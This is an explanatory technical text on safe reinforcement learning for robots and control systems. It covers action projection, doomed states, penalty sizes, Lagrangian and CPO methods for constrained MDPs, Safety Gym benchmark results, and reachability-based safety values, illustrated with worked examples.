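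Chang and colleagues traced the problem to the Q-function that estimates the value of each plan's final state. It was trained on the assumption that the policy would choose the actions, but the planner searches for the highest-scoring actions, so it tends to pick unfamiliar ones whose values the Q-function overestimates. Using the lowest estimate from several Q-functions reduced this error. The resulting method, MRS.Q, improved on leading model-free and model-based methods across more than 50 tasks. A predictor learned as a side task can therefore be useful for planning, but the designers also had to change how the agent estimates values.

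Those experiments measured reward, not compliance with limits. MR.Q's embedding may also lack the information needed to check a limit, because it only has to contain what helps predict the reward, the end of the episode and the next embedding. For example, if the battery charge of the cleaning robot from an earlier section had never affected any of these, the embedding could omit it, and a planner using that embedding could not check whether the charge stayed above a minimum.

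The model that Richens and colleagues recover covers the whole state, but the agent may be unable to consult it. They point out that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The information is spread across the policy's outputs for many queries. An engineer could collect these outputs, build the model and use it to check the agent's plans, which Richens and colleagues suggest as a way to make agents safer. Their 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so 100 queries for each would total 200,000. A robot whose position and speed vary continuously has infinitely many combinations, so the engineer would need a different method.

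## Which constraints depend on the future

An agent can satisfy some constraints by checking only the action itself, but for others it has to know what the action will lead to many steps later, when it may be too late to change course.

### Limits on the action itself

A robot's joints may have a maximum angle, and its motors a maximum torque. If the action is the commanded angle or torque, the agent can check the limit before it acts, without predicting anything. The simplest way to correct an illegal action is clipping, which moves each out-of-range number to the nearest allowed value.

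Some limits apply to several parts of an action together. Suppose two motors share a power supply of 10 units, and the policy outputs 9 and 5. Projection changes this to the closest allowed action, which takes 2 units from each motor and leaves 7 and 3. Scaling shrinks both numbers by the same factor, to about 6.4 and 3.6.

*ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of scaling to robot policies that learn by imitating demonstrations. These policies start from a random sequence of joint positions and adjust it in small steps until it forms a useful movement. ActSafeGuard starts from a sequence that meets set limits, which can cover each joint's position and how far it moves in one control step. It then shortens any adjustment that would break a limit, so the finished sequence meets them too.

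A policy can violate limits even when every demonstration obeys them. Ma and colleagues set the limits at the extremes of the demonstrations, and two policies trained on these data without a safeguard stayed within the position limits on only 51% and 23% of control steps. With ActSafeGuard, both stayed within them on every step. Their average success rates on four simulated tasks were 80% and 82%, compared with 75% and 83% without it. Clipping or projecting the actions after training also met every limit, with success rates of 75% to 80%.

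ActSafeGuard also runs during training, so the policy can learn how the safeguard will change its actions. When Ma and colleagues blocked this part of the learning signal, the robot still met every limit, but its success at placing a shoe fell from 98% to 3%. The method enforces only the limits that engineers specify by hand, and an arm can keep every joint within its range and still knock over a cup.

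Correcting actions can hide information from a reinforcement learner. If the limit is 8 and the policy proposes 9 or 12, the robot does 8 both times and earns the same reward, so the learner can't tell which proposal was closer to legal. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They found that it did more harm when the projection that corrects actions was the last layer of the policy than when the learner treated it as part of the environment. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, so that 12 is penalized more than 9. With suitable remedies, building the projection into the policy matched or outperformed the alternative in a range of environments.

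### Limits on the next state

In a data centre, the agent may control the computing load while the limit applies to the temperature. It then has to predict how its next action will change the temperature, but it doesn't need to predict anything else. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, trained a small model for this purpose. It predicts the restricted quantity c one step ahead:

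c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a

A neural network computes g, the effect of each unit of action, from the current state. Suppose the room is at 24 °C, the limit is 25 °C, and each unit of load adds half a degree in the next step. A proposed load of 4 would raise the temperature to 26 °C, so the safety layer reduces the load to 2. If at most one limit matters at a time, a short formula gives the projection.

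Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks of steering a ball or a spaceship between walls. For each task, they trained the predictor on 1,000 episodes of random actions, which ended whenever the agent crossed a limit, then added it to a model-free actor-critic method. After those random episodes, the agent violated no limits in any of the ten training runs per task. When the researchers instead penalised the agent for approaching the walls, a significant share of episodes ended in violations, however wide they made the penalised zone.

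A spaceship needs time to slow down, so a one-step prediction can come too late. Dalal and colleagues therefore made the layer intervene slightly before the spaceship reached a wall, with a margin of 0.05 units in a corridor 1 unit wide. They note that such an adjustment may not be practical in general, because some actions have long-term effects.

Control engineers describe this delay by a limit's relative degree. According to *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (2024), this is the number of times one must differentiate the restricted quantity with respect to time before the action appears. If the agent sets a vehicle's speed directly, a limit on position has relative degree 1. If it sets the force, which changes the acceleration, the relative degree is 2. The vehicle must then lose its momentum before it reaches the limit. One can often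 work out the relative degree from basic physics, but the stopping distance also depends on details such as mass and friction.

*Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (2017) gives an example in which an action is safe for one step but leads to a state where every action breaks the limit.

### Doomed states

A simple car shows how this happens. The car is d cells from a wall and has speed v. At each step, it can raise or lower its speed by one or keep it the same. It then moves forward by as many cells as its new speed. It can't reverse, and it crashes if d falls below zero.

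If the car brakes as hard as it can, it moves v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on down to 1. These add up to v(v − 1)/2, so the car can avoid the wall only if

d ≥ v(v − 1)/2

At speed 3, it needs three cells to stop. With d = 3, it moves two cells, then one, and stops exactly at the wall. With d = 2, it moves two cells and reaches the wall at speed 2. Its slowest possible next move is one cell, so the crash was already certain at d = 2, even though nothing had gone wrong yet.

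Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, define the relevant sets for systems that don't involve chance:

- The failure set contains the states that the agent must never enter. For the car, these are the states with d < 0.
- The safe set, or viability kernel, contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever. For the car, these are the states with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.
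- A doomed state is outside both sets. The agent hasn't failed yet, but it will within a finite number of steps, whatever it does. For the car, these are the states with 0 ≤ d < v(v − 1)/2.

At higher speeds, a crash can become unavoidable more steps before it happens. At speed 10, the car needs 45 cells to stop. With 44, it crashes on the ninth step of full braking, so a planner that looks only eight steps ahead would miss the crash.

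Randomness makes it harder to call any state safe. If gusts of wind can be arbitrarily strong, a drone always has some risk of crashing eventually. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a state as safe if some policy can avoid failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Storing the prediction as a rule

Suppose the car starts at rest, 10 cells from the wall, and always takes the highest speed its rule allows. One rule checks only that the next move won't take the car past the wall. The other uses a stored table calculated from the formula for the safe set.

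| Distance from the wall | 0 | 1–2 | 3–5 | 6–9 | 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest speed for the next move | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The two rules lead to these runs:

| Step | Distance check: speed | Distance left | Stored table: speed | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
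| 5 | 3 | −3 (crash) | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | | | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | | | 0 | 0 |

At step 4, the distance check allows a speed of 4 because the move ends exactly at the wall. At that speed the car needs six more cells to stop, so it crashes on the next step. With the stored table, the car brakes in time. From any state in the safe set, the car can always satisfy the table by lowering its speed by one, so it never runs out of permitted moves.

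The car with the table looks up its distance and chooses a speed without forecasting anything as it drives. Someone made the prediction earlier by working out the braking distances. Identifying which states are doomed is still necessary, but someone other than the agent can do it, and it can be done before the moment of decision.

When there is no simple formula, engineers can find the doomed states by working backwards from failure. They mark every state in which all actions lead to failure, then every state in which all actions lead to failure or to a marked state, and repeat the second step until they find no more. For the car, the first pass marks d = 0 at speed 2, because even the slowest move hits the wall. The second pass marks d = 2 at speed 3, because its best option leads to the first marked state. This calculation needs a dynamics model, but an agent can use the finished table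 of marked states without one. An agent can also learn the boundary from experience, as a later section explains.

In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) compare such stored rules with MPC, which needs an accurate model and enough computing power to plan in time. A stored rule needs neither once it is in use. They also prove that, for a given policy, the rule only has to allow the closest safe alternative to each action the policy proposes and exclude any unsafe action at least as close to the proposed one. For example, if the car's policy never tries to exceed speed 2, only the first two columns of the table matter.

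A stored rule can also serve as a safety filter, which replaces any action that would take the agent out of the safe set. With four cells left at speed 3, the policy might output speed 4, and the filter would replace it with speed 2. Markgraf and colleagues use projection in this way, and they count an action as safe only if some policy can keep meeting the limits afterwards. Working out which actions are safe is much harder than correcting an unsafe one.

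A fixed margin is simpler but wastes space. If the car's top speed is 4, a margin of six cells always leaves enough room to stop. But with that margin, a car that starts 10 cells away stops six cells short of the wall, even though it could have crept closer at low speed.

The stored table has its own weakness: it is correct only for the brakes that someone assumed when calculating it. On ice, the car would need a different table. (Limits that depend on weather or demand raise a similar problem, which a later section covers.)

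### How large a penalty prevents failure

Designers often leave the boundary for the agent to find and simply penalise failure. The penalty must be large enough to outweigh anything the agent could gain before it fails. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), an agent that fails stays in the failure state and loses C at every later step. The required size of C follows from comparing two totals:

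- An agent that stays safe forever earns at least r_min per step, for a discounted total of at least r_min/(1 − γ).
- An agent that becomes doomed earns at most r_max per step for H steps, then loses C per step from then on.

Staying safe is always better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

The table shows the result for rewards between 0 and 1.

| Steps before failure (H) | C must exceed, with γ = 0.9 | C must exceed, with γ = 0.99 |
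|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 193 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 37,600 | 1.7 |

The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay because the agent discounts later penalties. If the agent discounts heavily, the penalty may have to be enormous.

*Safe Value Functions* gives a more general theorem for a single penalty p at the moment of failure. If p exceeds some finite threshold p*, all optimal policies avoid failure from every state in the safe set and earn as much reward as the best safe policy. The theorem assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, that rewards are bounded, and that every state from which failure is unavoidable leads to failure within some fixed number of steps.

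The threshold also depends on how the designers write the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the satellite earned a reward only for resting at the target point, any penalty above zero was enough. When it instead earned a reward of 1 whenever it was near the right distance, whatever its speed, the penalty had to be 111, because a satellite that was bound to crash or drift out of range could still collect rewards on its way past.

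### Why the right penalty may not be enough

The theorem describes the optimal policy, but the agent still has to find it. Q-learning spreads information backwards gradually, as the corridor example showed, so a penalty takes time to reach the decision that caused the failure. Dalal and colleagues point out that the agent has to violate the limit often enough for this to happen. The longer the delay before failure, the more experience this is likely to take.

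Large penalties also make values hard to estimate. A 0.1% error in a network's estimate of a value of −37,600 is about 38, while the values of two safe actions may differ by less than 1. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can cause numerical problems and poor exploration. They leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety when a neural network represents the values or the policy.

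Another problem is that some popular methods, such as soft actor-critic, reward the agent for keeping its choices random. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, point out that the resulting policies can choose any action, including unsafe ones, so no finite penalty makes them completely safe. But with a large enough penalty, the most likely action in each state is safe, and engineers often use only that action after training.

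Rewarding randomness can even help, because it draws the agent away from the edge of the safe set, where fewer actions are safe. In one test, a pendulum earned more reward the closer it was to a 40° lean, but its motor was too weak to hold it there. Agents trained with a stronger preference for randomness stayed closer to upright and withstood larger disturbances. In a similar test, the same preference sometimes made a hopping robot just stand still.

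Penalties have had mixed results in experiments. Dalal and colleagues' penalised agents kept violating their limits. However, *Safe Value Functions* cites a benchmark in which penalties produced policies that met the limits and outperformed an algorithm designed for constraints. The theorem is a good reason to try a penalty, but engineers still have to test the resulting policy.

### Average, probabilistic and state-wise limits

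So far, any failure has been unacceptable. Many constraints are less strict. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common ways to write a safety constraint. Most of the differences come down to whether the limit applies to an average, to a probability or to every step. For a furnace that must not overheat, the three might look like this:

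| Type of limit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Expected total cost stays below a threshold | At most 1 minute of overheating per day on average |
| Probabilistic | The chance of any violation during a run stays below a threshold | No overheating on at least 99% of days |
| State-wise | The limit holds at every step | No overheating at any time |

A limit on average damage can allow large violations in individual episodes. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), the agent can repeatedly take an action that brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or it can stop. Under a strict limit of 5 units of damage, the best policy takes the action five times and then stops. Under an average limit of 5, the agent can earn the same average reward by taking the action with probability 5/6 at each step and otherwise stopping. The damage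 then averages 5, but it exceeds 5 in about a third of episodes and reaches 20 or more in about one in 38.

A tight enough average limit implies a probabilistic one, because the chance of any violation never exceeds the expected number of violations. If the furnace overheats for an average of 0.01 minutes per day, counting in whole minutes, it overheats on at most 1% of days. But the two limits aren't equivalent, as *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. If overheating always lasts 100 minutes, a furnace that overheats on 1% of days averages one minute per day. To meet the average limit of 0.01, it could overheat on at most one day in 10,000, which is much stricter than the 1% limit requires.

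A fixed penalty suits a state-wise limit better than a limit that permits some risk. *Safe Value Functions* describes an agent that can either stay safe for no reward or take a rewarding action that leads to failure. The limit lets the agent choose failure 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the agent always chooses failure, and with a penalty above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, both actions are worth the same, so every mixture is optimal, including always failing, and the penalty can't single out the 10% mixture that the designer wanted.

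### Safety during and after training

All these limits can apply to the finished policy alone or also to the agent while it is learning. The penalty theorem covers only the finished policy. This may be enough for an agent that learns in a simulator, but on a real robot, failures during training matter too. Eisele and colleagues call avoiding such failures training-time safety and treat it as a separate goal from the safety of the final policy.

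If the car starts with no knowledge of the boundary and learns from a penalty, it has to crash before the penalty has any effect. With the stored table as a safety filter, it can try random speeds from the first episode without crashing, provided the table is correct before training begins.

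## Limiting average cost without a model

A designer who has no table of safe states and doesn't know how large a penalty should be can state the limit directly and let the agent find the penalty during training. This is the standard model-free approach to constraints. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) proposed it as the main framework for research on safe exploration. They object to fixed penalties because nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce the required level of safety.

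### Rewards, costs and a limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal to an ordinary Markov decision process. After each step, the agent receives a reward and also a cost, often 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for any other. If J(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, the task is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. The totals may be discounted, and there may be several costs with separate limits.

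For example, a delivery robot might have two policies. The fast one earns a reward of 10 per episode and has a cost of 50. The slow one earns 4 and has a cost of 0. If the average cost can't exceed 25, the fast policy isn't allowed, and the slow one stays further below the limit than it needs to. The best solution chooses between them at random with equal probability, which gives an average reward of 7 and an average cost of 25. Ordinary Q-learning always takes the action with the highest value, so it can't represent this mixture. *Model-Free Algorithm and Regret Analysis for MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2020) extends Q-learning to produce policies that choose at random.

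Most methods combine reward and cost in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is a price per unit of cost, and it can't be negative. While the price stays fixed, the agent faces an ordinary problem in which each step earns the reward minus λ times the cost, so any model-free algorithm can work on it. The learner then adjusts the price using the cost it has just measured:

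λ ← max(0, λ + K (J_C − d))

The penalty weight on cost rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, at a rate set by the step size K. This update doesn't require predicting the next state.

In the delivery example, the Lagrangian is 10 − 25λ for the fast policy and 4 + 25λ for the slow one. Both equal 7 at λ = 0.12. This value of λ also measures how sensitive the robot's average reward is to the limit. If the limit rose from 25 to 26, the robot could drive fast in 52% of episodes, and its average reward would rise by 0.12.

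### Why the multiplier oscillates

At a price of 0.12, every mixture is equally good, so the price can't determine the right one, as with the fixed penalty in the previous section. Suppose the agent always switches completely to the better policy, with K = 0.001 and a starting price of zero. The price rises by 0.025 after each fast episode and reaches 0.125 after five. The slow policy is now better, so the agent uses it once, and the price drops to 0.1. The agent then alternates between the two policies. Its long-run average cost approaches 25, although neither policy has that cost on its own.

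A neural network changes its policy gradually, which can make the swings longer. Let p be the probability of driving fast. A policy-gradient method changes p in proportion to 6 − 50λ, the extra reward from driving fast minus λ times the extra cost. The multiplier λ changes in proportion to 50p − 25. While λ is below 0.12, p keeps rising. By the time λ reaches 0.12, p is well above one half, so λ continues to rise and pushes p well below one half. With step sizes of 0.01 for p and 0.001 for λ, starting from p = 0.5 and λ = 0, the expected cost swings between about 6 and 44. Each cycle takes about 40 updates, and the swings don't die away.

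Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the problem to the update rule. The price depends on the sum of all past differences from the limit, which control engineers call integral control, and it therefore reacts late. They replaced the rule with one that engineers use widely, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

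λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × sum of excesses + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The first term responds to the present cost, and the last term starts to act while the cost is still below the limit. In the delivery example, keeping K_I at 0.001 and adding only a proportional term with K_P = 0.01 lowers the peak cost from 44 to about 33. After about 25 updates, the cost is within 1 unit of the limit and p is close to one half.

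Stooke and colleagues tested the idea with PPO on simulated robots. With the ordinary update to the Lagrange multiplier, costs oscillated or overshot the limit in most environments. Adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillation, and in the example they show, adding a derivative term also removed the overshoot. A larger integral gain, K_I, reduced the oscillation too, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

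### Constrained policy optimisation

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced a different method, CPO, which solves a small constrained problem at every update instead of adjusting a price over time:

1. The agent runs its current policy and estimates two advantages for each action, one for reward and one for cost.
2. From these estimates, it predicts how a small change to the policy would affect total reward and total cost.
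3. It picks the change with the highest predicted reward, provided that the predicted cost is within the limit and the new policy stays close to the old one.

If the current cost is 20 and the limit is 25, one CPO update may raise the predicted cost by at most 5. The predictions use only samples from the old policy, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, so the new policy has to stay close to it. With this restriction, CPO has a worst-case bound on how far a single update can exceed the limit. In practice, the algorithm solves the optimization problem for each update only approximately.

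A later variant, C-TRPO, builds the limit into its measure of closeness between policies. *CSPO* (2026) says this makes updates more cautious near the limit. If a policy still exceeds the limit, C-TRPO temporarily updates it only to reduce cost.

### What "satisfied on average" permits

An average limit can allow large violations in individual episodes. Even if the delivery robot finds the equal mixture, half of its episodes have a cost of 50, twice the limit.

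Trained agents exploit this freedom too. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a double pendulum in a deterministic environment, where performing the task well tended to raise the safety cost. Agents trained with CPO and with a Lagrangian method met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others, so the cost varied widely between episodes.

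A designer can instead limit the average cost over only the worst episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk. In the delivery example, the worst half of episodes average 50, so a limit of 25 on that half would rule out the equal mixture. Sootla and colleagues tried a limit on the worst 1% of episodes. It failed on a robot arm and worked fairly well on two robots that roll on wheels or slide, but a significant number of episodes still exceeded the limit.

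### Late, rare and unseen violations

Even an average limit can be hard to enforce when the cost arrives long after the decision that caused it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost 200 steps away has a weight of 0.13. An accident with a cost of 50 then counts as 6.7, so a policy that leads to this accident in every episode satisfies a discounted limit of 25.

Using the undiscounted total, as Ray and colleagues did, removes this loophole but doesn't show which action caused the cost. If a car brakes too late on ice, a basic policy-gradient update penalizes every action before the crash. A higher multiplier increases all of those penalties without singling out the late braking. A learned estimate of future cost can target the penalty better, but it must first be trained to recognize the states where a crash is unavoidable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement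 Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, add that a limit close to zero makes the problem harder. An agent has thousands of chances to break such a limit in a long episode, and agents often either fail to improve or keep exceeding it.

Confirming that violations are rare takes many episodes. If a policy causes an accident in a fraction p of its episodes, the chance of n episodes in a row without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/10,000, this chance falls below 5% after about 30,000 episodes, so an engineer needs about that many accident-free episodes to conclude with 95% confidence that the accident rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one accident occurs along the way, the number rises to about 47,000. At a minute per episode, 30,000 episodes take about three weeks, and the count starts again whenever the policy changes.

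During training, the policy changes with each update. Ray and colleagues collected 30 episodes per update for their simpler robots, so an accident with a rate of 1 in 10,000 episodes would appear in about one update in 333. Suppose each accident has a cost of 10,000, which makes the true average 1 per episode, and the limit is 0.5. In nearly every update the measured cost is zero, so the penalty weight on cost falls even though the policy is over the limit. When an accident appears, the measured average is about 333, and the weight rises sharply. A learned dynamics model doesn't solve this problem if the accident depends on something missing from the model's data.

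As with fixed penalties, the agent has to commit violations to learn from them. Ray and colleagues consider this a fundamental limitation of model-free methods that don't replay old experience. As the policy gets safer, its new episodes contain fewer violations to learn from. If a batch contains none, the update follows the reward alone and may move the policy back towards the hazard. Replay lets the agent keep learning from old violations. Stooke and colleagues also point out that the convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so the agent may use many unsafe policies before the multiplier is large enough.

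### Safety Gym and its successors

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to measure progress on these problems. A simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box in a cluttered area. The three robots are Point, which slides and turns, the wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo. They must avoid obstacles such as marked hazard zones, fragile vases and moving objects, which appear in new positions in every episode. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe contact costs 1. Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average cost of 25 per episode, so a robot may be in unsafe contact for an average of 2.5% of the steps.

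The table shows averages over 18 environments, relative to ordinary PPO, which ignores the cost. TRPO is an older algorithm related to PPO. The third column shows how far the final policy exceeds the limit, and the last column covers all costs during training.

| Method | Reward | Excess over the limit | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
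| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit but lost at least two-thirds of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but exceeded the limit in nearly every environment, despite its theoretical bound. Ray and colleagues attribute this to CPO's approximations. With Doggo, the Lagrangian methods got almost no reward, although PPO without a limit learned to walk well.

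Some loss of reward is unavoidable, because the hazards often lie between the robot and its goal. The table doesn't show how much reward the best policy within the limit would earn. Ray and colleagues also tuned the methods by hand and warn that better settings may exist. Stooke and colleagues later achieved combinations of high reward and low cost that the ordinary multiplier method could not, so at least part of the loss came from the algorithms. Safety Gym is also a mild test of delayed costs, since each cost is recorded on the same step as the contact that causes it.

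Zhang and colleagues set a stricter goal in SafeRL-Kit, a collection of six tasks in which the final policy should take no unsafe steps. They compared TD3, which ignores the cost, with a Lagrangian method that replays stored experience. The table shows how often the final policies were unsafe in four of the tasks.

| Task | Unsafe steps, TD3 | Unsafe steps, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 95.3% | 27.2% |
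| Quadrotor that must stay near a path | 48.4% | 5.8% |
| Point robot in Safety Gym | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| Car in traffic | 3.8% | 1.9% |

The multiplier reduced violations in all four but didn't eliminate them. Zhang and colleagues also found that the results depended heavily on the multiplier's step size.

*GUARD* (2023) combines and extends Safety Gym and SafeRL-Kit. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmark studies report only the reward and cost of the final policy. Two methods can therefore look equally safe even if one caused many more accidents during training.

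In 2026, average limits were still the usual target for model-free methods. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, note that these methods bound only the expected total cost. Their own model-free method instead learns whether the policy will stay safe at every step, and it had almost no violations in tests on a set of continuous control tasks, some of them from a successor to Safety Gym. This suggests that the average limit is responsible for some of the earlier violations, and not only the lack of a model. (Later sections cover methods that learn which states are safe, and compare model-free baselines with SPOWL, which plans with a learned model.)

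### Zero violation in theory

Some model-free algorithms come with proofs that they respect the limit. Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, introduced Triple-Q, the first such algorithm to guarantee zero constraint violation without a simulator while its average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The constraint requires a quantity called utility to average at least ρ per episode, but a limit on cost can be rewritten in this form. Triple-Q keeps three kinds of number:

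- Q(s, a) estimates future reward.
- C(s, a) estimates future utility.
- Z records the shortfall in utility so far and plays the part of the multiplier.

The agent takes the action that maximizes Q + (Z/η)C, where η is a constant. It updates Q and C after every step but changes Z only once per block of episodes, so that the estimates have time to adjust to each value of Z. When updating Z, the algorithm aims for slightly more utility than the limit requires, by a margin that shrinks as the planned number of episodes K grows.

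The proof assumes a small table of states and actions, and a policy that meets the limit with some slack δ. It also requires the number of episodes, K, to be large enough that the margin is at most δ/2. For 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode and a slack of 1, this takes about 2 × 10²⁴ episodes, even with a large logarithmic factor left out. The algorithm may work with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't cover those cases. The regret grows like K^0.8, compared with √K for the best model-based algorithms that Wei and colleagues list. They leave open whether a model-free method can do better.

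"Zero violation" also has a weak meaning here. The theorem adds up the differences between the limit and each policy's expected utility, so a policy well within the limit can cancel one that breaks it. If the delivery robot drove fast for 1,000 episodes and slowly for another 1,000, its total violation would be zero.

Counting only the excesses prevents this cancellation. By this stricter measure, often called hard violation, the delivery robot's total would be 25,000. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm whose hard violation grows like √K. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) presents another that updates the policy and the multiplier together and also avoids cancellation. Both algorithms learn a model. *Rate-Optimal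 Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) proves a √K bound on hard violation for larger problems with a linear structure.

Even hard violation compares the limit with a policy's expected cost, not the cost of each episode. A single policy that chooses fast or slow at random has an expected cost of 25, so its hard violation is zero even though half its episodes cost 50. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) avoids this problem by adding up the excess at every step, without letting safe steps offset unsafe ones. Its algorithm is model-based because it records which states can follow each action. It uses this record to work backwards from the unsafe states, much like the calculation of doomed states in the previous section.

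Model-based guarantees are also stronger for agents that run without episodes and must limit their average cost per step. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) describes model-based algorithms with regret of order √T and zero violation after T steps. For a model-free policy-gradient method, both regret and violation are of order T^0.8. After a million steps, ignoring constants, the average regret per step is about 0.06 for the model-free method and 0.001 for the model-based ones. These results assume that the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does. Under a weaker assumption, a model-based algorithm still had a guarantee as of 2024, but no known model-free algorithm did. These bounds apply to particular algorithms, so a better model-free method may be possible.

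### Giving the agent a budget

A simpler remedy is to include the agent's remaining budget in its state, as Sootla and colleagues do. The budget starts at d and shrinks by each cost the agent incurs. Once it is negative, the agent receives a large fixed penalty at every further step instead of the normal reward. This changes only the environment, so designers can keep their usual learning algorithm and don't need a dynamics model.

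Suppose the delivery route has ten sections. Driving fast through a section earns 1 and costs 5, while driving slowly earns 0.4 and costs nothing. An agent that sees its budget of 25 can drive fast through five sections and slowly through the rest. Every episode then earns 7, the same as the random mixture's average, and costs exactly 25, so none exceeds the limit.

Sootla and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the optimal values approach those of a problem with an infinite penalty as the penalty grows. If that problem has a solution with finite loss, its best policy stays within the budget with probability 1. In practice, penalties of 10,000 or more led to more violations than a penalty of 100, probably because of numerical errors.

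After this change, PPO, TRPO and soft actor-critic stayed within the budget in every test episode on a pendulum task, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods sometimes exceeded it. Each method had 500 test episodes, from five training runs. By the same calculation as before, 500 episodes without a violation mean that the average violation rate is probably below 0.6%, though it may not be zero. In Safety Gym, the changed methods still went over budget in a few episodes, and their average reward was lower than with CPO or a Lagrangian method. Agents that trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 could also follow a new budget without further training.

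The remaining budget is a good warning when costs build up gradually. If the delivery robot's whole cost of 50 came from one collision at the end, the budget would stay at 25 until the collision, and the agent would still have to learn which earlier states lead to it. Sootla and colleagues note that their method doesn't address violations during training.

### Where an average limit is the right one

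A limit on average cost is appropriate when the harm depends only on the total and no single episode can do serious damage. Zhang and colleagues suggest energy consumption and the use of shared resources as examples, and Stooke and colleagues mention wear on a robot's parts. If the delivery robot's cost measured tyre wear, it wouldn't matter that half of the trips cause all the wear. Over 10,000 trips, the total would usually be within about 1% of the expected 250,000 units, so the owner could plan tyre replacements accurately.

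In such cases, a stricter limit would only reduce reward. If every trip had to stay below 25 and the robot couldn't change speed mid-trip, it would have to drive slowly every time and earn 4 instead of 7. Delayed costs also matter less, because the learner can correct its average before much harm accumulates. The same robot may need a different limit for its battery, since energy saved on one trip doesn't help if the battery runs out on the next.

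## Learning the safe states without a dynamics model

A robot whose battery must never run out has to recognise the states from which it can no longer avoid failure, because meeting the constraint on average isn't enough. In the car example, a person worked out these states from the braking distances. But an agent can also learn them from its own transitions, much as Q-learning learns values, without predicting the next state. This is the best argument against the claim that constraints require a learned model.

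### The worst moment instead of the total

The idea comes from control engineering, where Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a standard way to calculate which states are safe. Engineers first define a margin g(s), which is negative in failure states and zero or positive elsewhere. For the car, g can be the distance from the wall. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin along the best possible path:

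V(s) = the highest value any policy can achieve of min { g(s₀), g(s₁), g(s₂), … }

If V(s) is zero or more, some policy avoids failure forever, so the state is in the safe set. If V(s) is negative, the agent has already failed or will fail under every policy. For systems with disturbances such as wind, engineers assume the worst disturbance within known bounds.

The classical way to calculate the safe states divides the states into a grid and works backwards with a dynamics model. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, report that engineers have used it on systems with at most six state variables, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a grid for six variables has a trillion cells.

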